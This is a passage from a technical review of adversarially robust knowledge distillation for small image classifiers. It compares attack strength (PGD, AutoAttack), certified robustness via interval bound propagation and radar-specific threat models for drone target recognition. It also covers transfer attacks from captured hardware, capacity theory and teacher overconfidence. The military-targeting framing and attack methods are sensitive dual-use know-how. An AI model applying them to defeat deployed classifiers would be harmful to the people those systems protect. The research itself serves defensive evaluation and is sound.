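A PGD-20 score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and stronger attacks may lower it. Goldblum and colleagues ran several attacks on the MobileNetV2 student that ARD had trained from the TRADES WideResNet, and on the same network adversarially trained without a teacher. All the attacks used CIFAR-10 images and perturbations of at most 8/255. They included MI-FGSM, a variant of PGD that carries momentum from one step to the next, and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest alteration that changes the network's prediction.

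| Attack | Without a teacher | ARD student | Distillation gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 46.90% | 50.42% | 3.52 points |
| PGD, 20 steps, 100 restarts | 46.79% | 50.30% | 3.51 points |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 46.51% | 49.98% | 3.47 points |
| MI-FGSM, 20 steps | 50.82% | 55.16% | 4.34 points |
| DeepFool | 57.74% | 64.61% | 6.87 points |

The ARD student lost less than half a point of robust accuracy when the attack took 50 times as many steps, and the distillation gain hardly changed. The faster Fast-ARD student fell from 37.07% to 36.01%. DeepFool, the weakest attack in the table, made both networks look much more robust and nearly doubled the apparent distillation gain, so a weak test can exaggerate that gain as well as robust accuracy.

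The small drop under 1,000 steps is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. Croce and Hein found that, with a fixed step size, the error PGD maximizes usually levels off after a few steps, so they consider the number of steps a misleading measure of an attack's strength. All five attacks in the table also follow gradients, so a network that masks its gradients well might withstand them without being robust.

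AutoAttack covers more of these possibilities. One of its two PGD variants replaces the usual classification loss with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{z_{\text{wrong}}-z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{\text{first}}-z_{\text{third}}}$$

The numerator of the DLR loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the correct class's raw score. The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 6, 3 and 0, and the first class correct, the DLR is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 gives −300/600, which is still −0.5, so inflated scores like those from defensive distillation cannot flatten this loss. AutoAttack uses a version that targets each of nine wrong classes in turn. Its Square Attack uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 altered versions of each image.

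Croce and Hein compared versions of PGD on 43 models. The models' average robust accuracy was 54.84% against the best fixed-step version using the classification loss, and 48.53% against Croce and Hein's self-adjusting version with the DLR loss. They still recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test for a new defence.

The scores of small, adversarially trained networks seem to differ by a few points at most between PGD and AutoAttack. In *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025), a small CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained without a teacher scored 42.34% under PGD-20 and 40.85% under AutoAttack. The RSLAD results reported by *CIARD* and by Zi and colleagues suggest a larger difference for a distilled MobileNetV2, with 53.25% under a 20-step PGD attack and 50.17% under AutoAttack. These two figures come from different papers, so part of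 the difference may have another cause.

When methods score close together, the choice of attack can change which one looks best. *CARD* (2026) tests an addition to existing distillation methods. Adding it to AdaAD for a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.20 points but lowered it under PGD-20 by 0.49. The improvements reported for new methods are often this small. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) reports 50.86% under AutoAttack for a MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-10, which is 0.58 points above the best earlier method in its comparison, or 58 of the 10,000 test images. An engineer choosing between methods this close should compare them under AutoAttack and train each student several times.

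Clean distillation takes the least compute of these methods and needs this scrutiny most. Melis and colleagues trained a student on a robust teacher's soft labels for unaltered CIFAR-10 images. The student was more accurate than its teacher on clean images, but under AutoAttack it scored 0.52% and the teacher 42.48%. A student trained on altered images instead scored 41.64%. Goldblum and colleagues had earlier used clean images to distill a robust ResNet-18 into a MobileNetV2, which scored 38.21% under PGD-20. Because the teacher and student were also different, the results do not show how much of that robustness AutoAttack would have removed.

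### Proving robustness

An attack can show that a network is vulnerable at a given image, but a failed attack cannot show that it is safe there. Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no alteration within the budget changes the answer. For an image *x* of class *y*, a program called a verifier has to show that the correct class keeps the highest score everywhere within the budget:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\min_{i\neq y}\;\big[z_y(x+\delta)-z_i(x+\delta)\big]>0$$

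Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the student classifies the image correctly under every allowed perturbation. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound. Exact verification can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

A much faster method, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes a range guaranteed to contain every possible output, though the range may be wider than necessary. It starts with the lowest and highest values each pixel can take and works out the resulting range for each layer in turn. If a layer has weights *W* and offsets *b*, and its inputs lie within a distance *r* of the midpoint μ, its outputs lie within |*W*|*r* of *W*μ + *b*.

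The ranges become too wide because IBP doesn't track how values depend on each other. Suppose a pixel lies between 0.47 and 0.53, two units in the network both copy it, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always zero, but IBP treats the copies as independent and returns a range from −0.06 to 0.06. Over many layers, these errors build up until the range is too wide to prove robustness.

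Training can keep the ranges narrow. Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, adds the IBP bounds to robust distillation:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q(x')\big)+\alpha\,L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

The first term is the same as ARD's, with the temperature set to 1. *L*_IBP is the classification loss computed from the worst score differences that IBP allows. Here α weights certification, whereas in ARD it weights the teacher. The teacher, an adversarially trained network, affects only the first term. After training, a slower and more precise verifier computes certified accuracy.

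The results below come from digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and TinyImageNet, a harder set of small photographs. AA stands for accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Data and budget | Teacher, clean | Teacher, AA | Student, clean | Student, AA | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
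| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the student's true robust accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, a far narrower range than any attack alone could give. Melis and colleagues put the teachers' certified accuracy at about zero, because the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. This means that the teachers' robustness is very hard to prove, not that they are fragile.

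A student with provable robustness at 8/255 has clean accuracy almost 20 points lower than its teacher's. A target recognition model that misclassifies nearly half of unaltered images would be of little use, even if its robustness were proven. At 2/255 the gap is about 9 points, but the guarantee covers only much smaller changes to the image.

The soft labels themselves seem to add little certified accuracy. MTL-IBP, a similar method that trains on ordinary class labels, reached 35.41% at 8/255, 0.43 points below AD-CERT. SortNet, a network with a specialised design, reached 40.39% at that budget, with slightly better clean accuracy than AD-CERT. Melis and colleagues gave the teacher and student the same seven-layer design, so their experiments do not show what happens to certified robustness when the student is much smaller than its teacher.

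A proof that the teacher is robust would not automatically cover the student either. Lamb and colleagues try to bound δ, the largest difference between the two networks' probabilities anywhere within the perturbation budget. They use PGD to find a lower bound on δ and a simplified linear version of the networks to find a guaranteed upper bound. If the teacher's probability for the correct class exceeds that for every other class by more than 2δ throughout the budget, the student must give the same answer. Showing that the teacher has this margin requires another proof, which Melis and colleagues' results suggest is hard to obtain for an adversarially trained network.

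### What a pixel budget leaves out

PGD, AutoAttack and certification, as used here, all assess robustness to an opponent who can change every stored pixel by up to a fixed amount. An opponent who can only alter the scene has different options. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAIPAS* that limiting pixel changes does not ensure that a radar could produce the altered image. A radar forms an image by combining echoes collected from several positions, so an opponent on the ground cannot adjust each pixel separately.

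In this respect the pixel test is too harsh, but it can also be too lenient. A physical change near a target may alter a small part of the image by much more than the 8/255 the test allows. The usual argument for 8/255 is that people hardly notice such a change, but this is less relevant to radar. Lemeire and colleagues note that people already find radar images hard to read and tend to rely on algorithms, so an attacker has less need to be subtle.

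Simulation studies have found that physical changes to a scene can mislead radar classifiers. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing angle, but Lemeire and colleagues dropped that assumption and still reported a fooling rate of 69.1% against AConvNet, a classifier designed for radar images, when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. They know of no physical demonstration against a real radar system. It is therefore uncertain how well these results carry over to the field, and a student's AutoAttack score cannot resolve that uncertainty. Designers would need separate tests with simulated physical changes, and eventually with measured radar data.

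### Captured hardware and shared weaknesses

White-box tests are reasonable for drones because opponents capture the hardware and can copy it, as CSIS reports from Ukraine. Papernot and colleagues report that an attacker without the parameters can train a similar network and make adversarial examples for it, which often fool the original network too.

Distillation may make this kind of transfer easier. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) made adversarial examples from 5,000 ImageNet photographs to fool a ResNet-50 teacher, then tested the successful ones on several ResNet-18 networks. These images succeeded 44.2% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained without the teacher and 48% to 52% of the time against distilled students, depending on the distillation method. In a similar test with another teacher and student, adversarial examples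 made against an unrelated network fooled distilled and independent students about equally often. The students had therefore picked up some of their teacher's particular weaknesses and had not become more fragile in general.

The effect was modest and did not appear when the teacher was a transformer, a very different type of network from the student. Ojha and colleagues also studied ordinary distillation, so a robust teacher might pass on fewer weaknesses. But training many students from one robust teacher is one of the main ways the method saves resources. If a military did this for several types of drone, an attack developed on one captured model might also work on the others. Developers can check for this before deployment by making adversarial examples on each student and testing them on the rest. If too many transfer, they could train some of the students with a different teacher.

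## How much robustness is lost because the student is small?

On small photographs, a student with a twentieth of its teacher's parameters is usually one to six percentage points less robust than the teacher. The same small network is even less robust when trained without a teacher. But size causes only part of the loss, because the choice of training method can affect robustness as much as a fivefold difference in parameters. Unless another dataset is named, the figures below are for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

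### Gap and gain in the ARD experiments

Goldblum and colleagues published the PGD-20 attack results needed to calculate ARD's teacher gap (teacher minus student) and distillation gain (student minus the same network trained without a teacher).

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 teacher | 56.61% | 28.36% |
| MobileNetV2 student, ARD | 50.42% | 27.64% |
| MobileNetV2 without a teacher | 46.90% | 22.80% |
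| Teacher gap | 6.19 points | 0.72 points |
| Distillation gain | 3.52 points | 4.84 points |

The student has about 5% of the teacher's parameters, uses 1.4% of its computation, and keeps 89% of its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The same small network trained without distillation already reaches 83% of the teacher's robust accuracy. Distillation therefore recovers only 3.52 of the 9.71 percentage points between that network and the teacher, or a little over a third.

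On CIFAR-100, distillation closes 4.84 points of the 5.56-point robustness gap between student and teacher. However, this teacher misclassifies 72% of the altered images, so a student can match it without being very robust. Because a small gap can come from either a good student or a poor teacher, the absolute scores are needed to tell which.

ARD's gain in robustness depends on which network trained without a teacher it is compared with. A MobileNetV2 trained with TRADES reached 44.79% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and ARD's gain over that network would be 5.63 points. The strongest network trained without a teacher is the fairer comparison, since an engineer who had no teacher would pick it. With the non-robust ResNet-18 as teacher, ARD's student was 2.29 points less robust than the network trained without a teacher.

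### Students that beat their teachers

The MobileNetV2 distilled from the adversarially trained ResNet-18 scored 50.22%, compared with 44.46% for its teacher, a teacher gap of −5.76 points, with about a fifth as many parameters.

The most likely explanation is that this teacher was poorly trained. Even the MobileNetV2 trained without a teacher was more robust, at 46.90%. Zi and colleagues later used standard adversarial training on a ResNet-18 and reached 49.11% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack and 83.38% on clean images. Goldblum and colleagues' ResNet-18 had only 76.54% clean accuracy, so different attack settings cannot explain the whole gap. If their teacher had been as good as Zi and colleagues' model, the student's lead would have been about one point.

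Students also become more robust when taught by a teacher of the same design. With ARD, robustness rose from 44.46% to 51.21% for a ResNet-18 and from 46.90% to 47.95% for a MobileNetV2. Since each student is the same size as its teacher, the improvement must come from the second round of training. Zi and colleagues saw something similar with RSLAD and called it robust underfitting, meaning that one round of adversarial training leaves some of a network's potential unused.

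Distillation provides some of its benefit even without a large teacher. On CIFAR-10, ARD gains 1.05 points with a MobileNetV2 teacher and 3.52 points with the WideResNet.

A teacher's robust accuracy need not be a ceiling for its student's. ARD uses only the teacher's outputs on clean images, so the teacher's mistakes on altered images never enter the student's training. Weak teacher training cannot be the only explanation for students that outperform their teachers, because Huang and colleagues' ResNet-18 student overtook a reasonably strong WideResNet teacher under AutoAttack after training with a larger perturbation budget than the test used.

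### The loss under AutoAttack

*Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* introduces a method called CGARD and has the best recent data for calculating the gap and gain under AutoAttack. The teacher is again a WideResNet-34-10, and the students are a ResNet-18 and a MobileNetV2.

CGARD alters every training image twice. One copy, *x*′, is meant to mislead the student. The other, *x*″, stays within the same budget but must leave the teacher at least as confident in the correct class as it was on the original. Each of ten search steps changes both copies to increase the disagreement between the student's output on *x*′ and the teacher's output on *x*″. If a step makes the teacher less confident than on the original, the search resets *x*″ to the original image. The student then learns from the teacher's outputs on both copies. With *p* for the teacher's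 probabilities and *q* for the student's, as before, it minimises:

$$0.3\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x'')\,\|\,q(x')\big)+0.7\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,q(x')\big)$$

For a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, either term alone gave about 51.8% under AutoAttack, and the two together gave 52.46%.

The teacher and both small networks also went through squeeze training, so all three can be compared under one training method. Squeeze training is a form of adversarial training without a teacher, in which a network makes its own high-loss and low-loss copies of each image. The parameter counts below come from Goldblum and colleagues, and AA is accuracy under AutoAttack.

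| Network | Parameters | Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AA | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46.2 million | Squeeze (teacher) | 84.75% | 54.33% | 59.40% | 29.19% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | Adversarial | 82.50% | 48.04% | 57.52% | 24.68% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | Squeeze | 83.43% | 50.01% | 55.75% | 26.04% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | CGARD | 82.96% | 52.46% | 56.93% | 28.49% |
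| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | Adversarial | 79.99% | 45.11% | 56.00% | 23.25% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | Squeeze | 80.05% | 47.12% | 54.53% | 24.64% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.3 million | CGARD | 82.19% | 50.86% | 56.79% | 27.66% |

With squeeze training alone, the MobileNetV2's robust accuracy is 7.21 points lower than the WideResNet's on CIFAR-10 and 4.55 points lower on CIFAR-100. These gaps are probably the best available estimate of how much robustness is lost by using the smaller network, before distillation. CGARD recovers about half of the loss on CIFAR-10 and two thirds on CIFAR-100. It also raises the MobileNetV2's clean accuracy by about two points on both datasets.

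CGARD leaves a gap of 3.47 points on CIFAR-10. ARD, with the same teacher and the same MobileNetV2, reached 48.67%, leaving a gap of 5.66 points. At least 2.19 of those points were due to the training method, since CGARD recovered them without enlarging the network. A better method might recover some of the remaining 3.47 points, so they may not all be due to the student's size.

Zi and colleagues report a second set of AutoAttack figures. The next table compares each student with the strongest version of the same network trained without a teacher in the same study. RSLAD's teacher was a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 and a larger WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-100.

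| Method and data | Student | Teacher gap | Distillation gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1.59 points | 2.26 points |
| RSLAD, CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 2.91 points | 3.00 points |
| RSLAD, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 3.33 points | 2.76 points |
| RSLAD, CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 3.91 points | 1.41 points |
| CGARD, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1.87 points | 2.45 points |
| CGARD, CIFAR-10 | MobileNetV2 | 3.47 points | 3.74 points |
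| CGARD, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.70 points | 2.45 points |
| CGARD, CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 1.53 points | 3.02 points |

The MobileNetV2 has the larger gap in every pair, as expected if size matters. The gains are modest and fairly steady, between about 1.4 and 3.7 points. A teacher probably won't make a small network as robust as a large one, but the gain requires no extra computation on the onboard processor.

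### What theory says about network size

Mądry and colleagues found early evidence that robustness needs capacity. Under adversarial training, their smallest MNIST networks predicted the same class for every image. The loss under attack fell as they kept doubling the network's size. On CIFAR-10, a network ten times as wide also fitted the adversarial images better than the narrower one did.

These experiments used one training method and a few closely related networks. They also don't show whether a small network fails because it can't represent a robust solution or because adversarial training doesn't find one. A network that collapses to a single class may still be able to represent a robust solution that training with a teacher could find. The experiments give no evidence that recognizing vehicles in radar images takes a network of the same size as recognizing handwritten digits, even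 though MNIST and the MSTAR radar set both have ten classes.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, tried to explain the need for capacity mathematically. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant *L*, the fastest rate at which a network's output can change as its input changes. A network with a small *L* is smooth, so a small perturbation cannot move its output far. For *n* training images with *d* numbers each and a network with *p* parameters, their law states, leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the noise:

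$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A network with about *n* parameters may be able to fit *n* training examples, but fitting them smoothly takes about *nd* parameters, where *d* is the input dimension. If the student has a twentieth of the teacher's parameters, the lower bound on its Lipschitz constant *L* is about 4.5 times as high as the teacher's.

In outline, the proof starts with random labels, each +1 or −1, and a single smooth function chosen in advance. In high dimensions a smooth function stays close to its average on nearly all inputs (isoperimetry), so it can hardly output +1 on half the images and −1 on the other half. The probability that it fits all *n* labels is at most about exp(−*nd*/*L*²). A network with *p* parameters can represent roughly exp(*p*) noticeably different functions. For there to be a fair chance that at least one of them fits the labels, *p* must be at least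 about *nd*/*L*².

This argument covers every possible setting of the parameters, so it applies whether or not a teacher helped to find them. Bubeck and Sellke conclude that distilled networks are also subject to the law, and a version of their theorem extends it to networks with most of their parameters set to zero, as after pruning. Distillation can still improve robustness because the law gives only a lower limit on *L*. A small adversarially trained network may have an *L* well above that limit, and a teacher can bring it closer.

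The law rests on several assumptions:

- The images follow a distribution with the isoperimetry property, or a mixture of such distributions.
- The labels contain some noise, and the network fits the training data more closely than the noise should allow. A network that stops training before this point escapes the law, and so might a student that matches soft labels without fitting the noisy ones.
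- The parameters are not extremely large.
- The main result uses squared error and Euclidean distance, which adds up changes over all pixels, whereas the usual tests limit the change to each pixel separately.

The law also doesn't cover new images. Bubeck and Sellke show this indirectly in their proof that about *nd* parameters can be enough. Their example is a function that stores every training image and places a smooth bump over each one. It is smooth and fits the training data, but it outputs zero for any image far from all the stored ones, so it would be useless as a classifier.

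The law's estimate for CIFAR-10 depends heavily on the value used for *d*. The dataset has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so setting *d* to 3,072 makes *nd* about 154 million, more than three times the size of the WideResNet teacher. But real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, and Bubeck and Sellke think a smaller effective dimension is the right value for *d*. For MNIST they try values from 15 to 150. The same values would give CIFAR-10 a range of 0.75 to 7.5 million parameters, which includes the MobileNetV2's 2.3 million.

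For a radar set like MSTAR, with about 2,700 training images of 7,744 pixels, the law gives a requirement of 21 million parameters based on pixel count, but only 40,000 to 400,000 based on the same effective dimensions. Even a small drone network might exceed the second estimate. That estimate is low mainly because there are so few images to fit, and a network that fits them smoothly may still fail to recognise a vehicle from an angle missing from the training set.

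Bubeck and Sellke call their applications to real data highly speculative, and their ImageNet prediction depends heavily on the effective dimension they assume. They assume it is about a hundredth of the pixel count and predict that a robust network needs at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. They also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would reduce the prediction to about 560 million parameters, within the range of networks that already existed.

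Later theory has weakened the case that robustness generally requires *nd* parameters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) suggests that about *n* may be enough for other kinds of data. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) finds that the number needed to fit training data robustly depends on how large the perturbations are compared with the distance between differently labelled images. For tiny perturbations, about the square root of *n* is enough, apart from logarithmic factors, but with 50,000 CIFAR-sized images the perturbations would have to be less than a ten-millionth of that distance, which is too small to matter in practice.

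Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, analyze robustness on training images separately from robustness on new images. They consider two classes separated by at least a certain distance, so a robust classifier must exist. For *N* training images with *d* pixel values each, about *Nd* parameters are enough to classify all of them robustly, and no network with fewer than about √(*Nd*) can do so for every such dataset. For CIFAR-10, the number of parameters required is therefore between 12,000 and 154 million, ignoring constants. Both the student and the teacher are within that range, so the result doesn't show whether the teacher has enough parameters and the student too few.

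A network may need to be far larger to resist attacks on new images. Li and colleagues prove that some pairs of classes need a network whose size grows exponentially with *d*, even if a flat boundary separates the classes and the perturbations are arbitrarily small. If the images vary in only *k* ways, the size grows exponentially with *k* instead. They suspect this explains why networks often resist attacks on training images but not on test images.

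This worst-case result proves that hard pairs of classes exist, but a set of ten vehicle types might be much easier. It also covers only what a network can represent, not how training finds a solution. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the law of robustness more directly to performance on new images. It shows that a smooth network that fits noisy training labels too closely must have a higher error under attack on new images than on the training images. However, the result concerns smoothness and does not give a number of parameters, so a designer cannot use it to decide how large the student should be.

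### Architecture and training recipe

A network with fewer parameters can be more robust than a larger one. *ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) compared a ResNet-50 with a MobileNetV3 that has less than a fifth as many parameters. On CIFAR-100, the MobileNetV3 was more robust, both with and without a teacher.

ProARD trains students of many sizes at once. It starts from one large network whose parts can each shrink in width, depth or number of internal channels, which gives more than 10¹⁹ possible students that share parameters. It trains the largest version with TRADES, then uses it as the teacher, with RSLAD as the distillation loss. Training introduces the smaller students in three stages, first varying the width (or the filter size in a MobileNet), then also the depth, and finally the internal channels as well. Picking sizes at random from the start gave much worse students.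 After training, a search uses a small network that predicts each candidate's accuracy to find the best student within a given limit on operations.

| Network and training | Parameters | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, TRADES | 24 million | 84.7% | 52.6% | 54.6% | 25.8% |
| ResNet-50, RSLAD | 24 million | 86.0% | 52.6% | 55.3% | 26.5% |
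| ResNet-50 type, ProARD | 25–27 million | 87.0% | 54.2% | 60.1% | 25.9% |
| MobileNetV3, TRADES | 4 million | 80.0% | 48.6% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| MobileNetV3, RSLAD | 4 million | 81.2% | 50.5% | 54.9% | 28.7% |
| MobileNetV3 type, ProARD | 5 million | 80.6% | 50.9% | 55.3% | 27.8% |

On CIFAR-10 the larger network is ahead again, so neither design is better everywhere. On CIFAR-100, ProARD's students are 0.6 and 0.9 points less robust than RSLAD's, although Mousavi and colleagues describe them as equal or superior to separately trained ones. ProARD's students also have more parameters, because the search limits operations but not memory. There are no AutoAttack results for any of these networks.

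The practical attraction of ProARD is that it needs little compute to train models for many devices. Mousavi and colleagues report that it uses a sixtieth of the compute RSLAD needs for 50 different devices. If so, training ProARD takes less compute than a single RSLAD run, even though ProARD needs 660 epochs and RSLAD normally takes 300. The comparison presumably includes training a new teacher for each RSLAD run, but a developer would reuse the same teacher.

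The training recipe can also change which model is more robust. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Zi and colleagues' MobileNetV2 was slightly more robust than their ResNet-18 under AutoAttack (46.32% versus 45.83%). In the CGARD experiments, the ResNet-18 led by almost three points. Both used the same two architectures and the same basic method, so details of the training must have made the difference.

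One such detail is when to stop training. Zi and colleagues' ResNet-18 trained without a teacher lost 2.19 points of robustness between its best checkpoint and the end of training. This is robust overfitting, in which robustness keeps rising on training images but falls on test images. The RSLAD student lost only 0.17 points. A teacher may therefore help partly by making the stopping point less important, and a comparison that ignores this will exaggerate the gain from distillation.

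A better training method can match an older form of distillation. In the CGARD experiments, squeeze training without a teacher brought the ResNet-18 to 50.01% on CIFAR-10, the same score as ARD with a WideResNet teacher. For the MobileNetV2, ARD scored 1.55 points higher, so the teacher helped the smaller network more.

Larger students are still more robust when the distillation method is good. Under squeeze training, robustness increases with size across the three networks on both datasets, and with RSLAD and CGARD the ResNet-18 always beats the MobileNetV2. But the ResNet-18's lead after distillation is only 0.6 to 1.6 points, and it has about five times the parameters and needs six times the operations. The networks also differ in design, so size may not explain all of that lead.

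A cleaner test would shrink one design in steps and change nothing else. ProARD comes close to this. In it, Mousavi and colleagues report that their ResNet at 65% of full width was nearly as accurate and robust on CIFAR-10 as the largest version. An engineer with a fixed chip should therefore try several designs that fit it, each with a strong training recipe, before concluding that the chip is too small.

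## Why can a stronger teacher produce a weaker student?

A more robust teacher helps its student only up to a point, and some of the most robust teachers produce students weaker than the same network trained without a teacher. Zi and colleagues first reported this limit when they introduced RSLAD. Their student became more robust as the teacher grew, until the teacher was moderately larger than the student, and then became less robust. They called this robust saturation. The usual explanation is a capacity gap, meaning that a small network cannot imitate a much larger one.

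Goldblum and colleagues had found a similar failure when students trained on clean images gained little robustness from robust WideResNet teachers. But RSLAD trains the student on attacked images, so this failure needs another explanation. All the experiments on this failure have used small photographs, mostly from CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

### Teacher size is a poor explanation

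For *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, two researchers at the Korean university KAIST took 15 teachers from RobustBench, a public collection of robust networks, and distilled each into a ResNet-18 by six methods. RobustBench names its networks after the first author of the paper behind them. These are the RSLAD results for four of the teachers:

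| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | 56.94% | 52.21% |
| Gowal, WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 63.38% | 41.08% |
| Rebuffi, WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.20% | 50.94% |
| Bartoldson, WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 73.71% | 44.07% |

The same ResNet-18 reached 46.46% with TRADES and no teacher. Compared with that baseline, it scored more than two points lower with the most robust teacher and almost six points higher with the least robust of the four.

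Size doesn't explain this. The Gowal and Rebuffi teachers are about equally robust, and the Gowal network is the closest of the four in size to the student, yet its student did worst. One of the other teachers was a ResNet-18, so there was no capacity gap, and its students averaged only 45.37% over the six methods. Across all 15 teachers, the correlation between a teacher's robust accuracy and its students' average was about −0.33. With so few teachers, that is too weak to show that robust teachers do harm in general, but it gives no reason to choose a teacher by its robustness.

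How much harm a bad teacher does depends on the baseline. Standard adversarial training with PGD and no teacher gave 40.85%, and ARD with the Gowal teacher gave 40.79%. For a MobileNetV2, the figures were 41.54% and 41.47%. Compared with standard adversarial training, the Gowal teacher neither helped nor harmed these students, and TRADES would have been a better choice.

### Confident labels and overfitting

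The students of the bad teachers showed robust overfitting. Their robust accuracy on test images peaked around epoch 100 to 110, soon after a planned cut in the learning rate, and then fell. The KAIST researchers traced this to the teacher's confidence. When PGD altered an image to fool the student, the bad teachers still gave the correct class nearly all the probability. The good teachers usually ranked the correct class first too, but gave it a lower probability.

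The researchers measured this with what they call adversarial transferability. Write *x*′ for the image altered against the student and *x*_T for the same image altered against the teacher. The student's attack transfers if the teacher's output on *x*′ is at least as close to its output on *x*_T as to its output on the clean image:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x)\big)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x_T)\big)$$

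Suppose a teacher outputs (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) for a clean picture of a tank and (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) under an attack crafted against the teacher itself. If an attack crafted against the student moves the teacher's output to (0.60, 0.33, 0.07), the new output's divergence is 0.31 from the clean output and 0.08 from the output under the teacher's own attack. The student's attack counts as transferable because the second divergence is smaller, even though the teacher still answers "tank". If the student's attack moves the teacher's output only to (0.88, 0.10, 0.02), the divergences are 0.003 and 0.50, and the attack doesn't transfer.

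The researchers also measured how much a student depends on the particular images it trained on. They trained students on separate halves of CIFAR-10 and attacked each one on the same test images. Their measure, adversarial variance, is the average KL divergence between the students' outputs and their geometric mean. It is one of three parts of the expected loss under attack, along with label noise and the error the students share.

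| Teacher | Student attacks that transfer | Adversarial variance | Student's fall from its peak (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 98.1% | 0.006 | 0.15 points |
| Rebuffi | 67.7% | 0.027 | 0.20 points |
| Bartoldson | 19.9% | 0.083 | 5.44 points |
| Gowal | 14.9% | 0.306 | 7.01 points |

Across all 15 teachers, the share of attacks that transfer correlates at about 0.94 with the students' average robust accuracy. But the share depends on the student as well as the teacher, so a student that overfits might be lowering it. A better test of cause and effect mixed the correct hard label into the good Rebuffi teacher's soft labels in increasing proportions. As the labels became more confident, variance and overfitting both rose. Nothing else about the teacher had changed, so confident labels can evidently cause overfitting by themselves.

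In another experiment, the researchers trained a student of the Bartoldson teacher on all 50,000 images for 90 epochs, then continued with only the 4,839 images on which attacks transferred. The student reached 44.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 43.05% when training continued on the other 45,161 images and 44.42% when it continued on all of them. So in the later part of training, fewer than a tenth of the images were nearly as useful as the full set.

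### Giving confident labels less weight

Throwing away 90% of the images would be wasteful, so the researchers gave each image a weight instead. They named the method SAAD, for Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation. The weight is the entropy of the teacher's output on the altered image, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one class has all the probability:

$$w=H\big(p(x')\big)=-\sum_i p_i(x')\ln p_i(x'),\qquad \text{loss}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\,L_n$$

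*L*ₙ is the ordinary distillation loss for image *n*. In the tank example, the transferable attack gets a weight of 0.86 and the other gets 0.42. With ten classes, the maximum weight is ln 10, or 2.30. A very confident teacher gives weights close to zero.

Entropy is a rough substitute for transferability, used because computing *x*_T for every image would require a separate attack on the large teacher. Given a random transferable image and a random non-transferable one, entropy ranks them correctly 77% of the time. The researchers also prove a lower bound on transferability in terms of entropy, but they concede that the bound is uninformative when a teacher is overconfident, which is the case that matters.

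SAAD builds on AdaAD with IGDM, an addition that also matches how the two networks' outputs change between the clean and the altered image. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

| Student and teacher | TRADES, no teacher | ARD | RSLAD | AdaAD | AdaAD with IGDM | SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Bartoldson | 46.46% | 41.66% | 44.42% | 44.55% | 44.94% | 50.34% |
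| ResNet-18, Gowal | 46.46% | 40.79% | 40.57% | 43.27% | 44.76% | 50.35% |
| MobileNetV2, Bartoldson | 46.50% | 41.24% | 42.56% | 43.01% | 43.57% | 49.88% |
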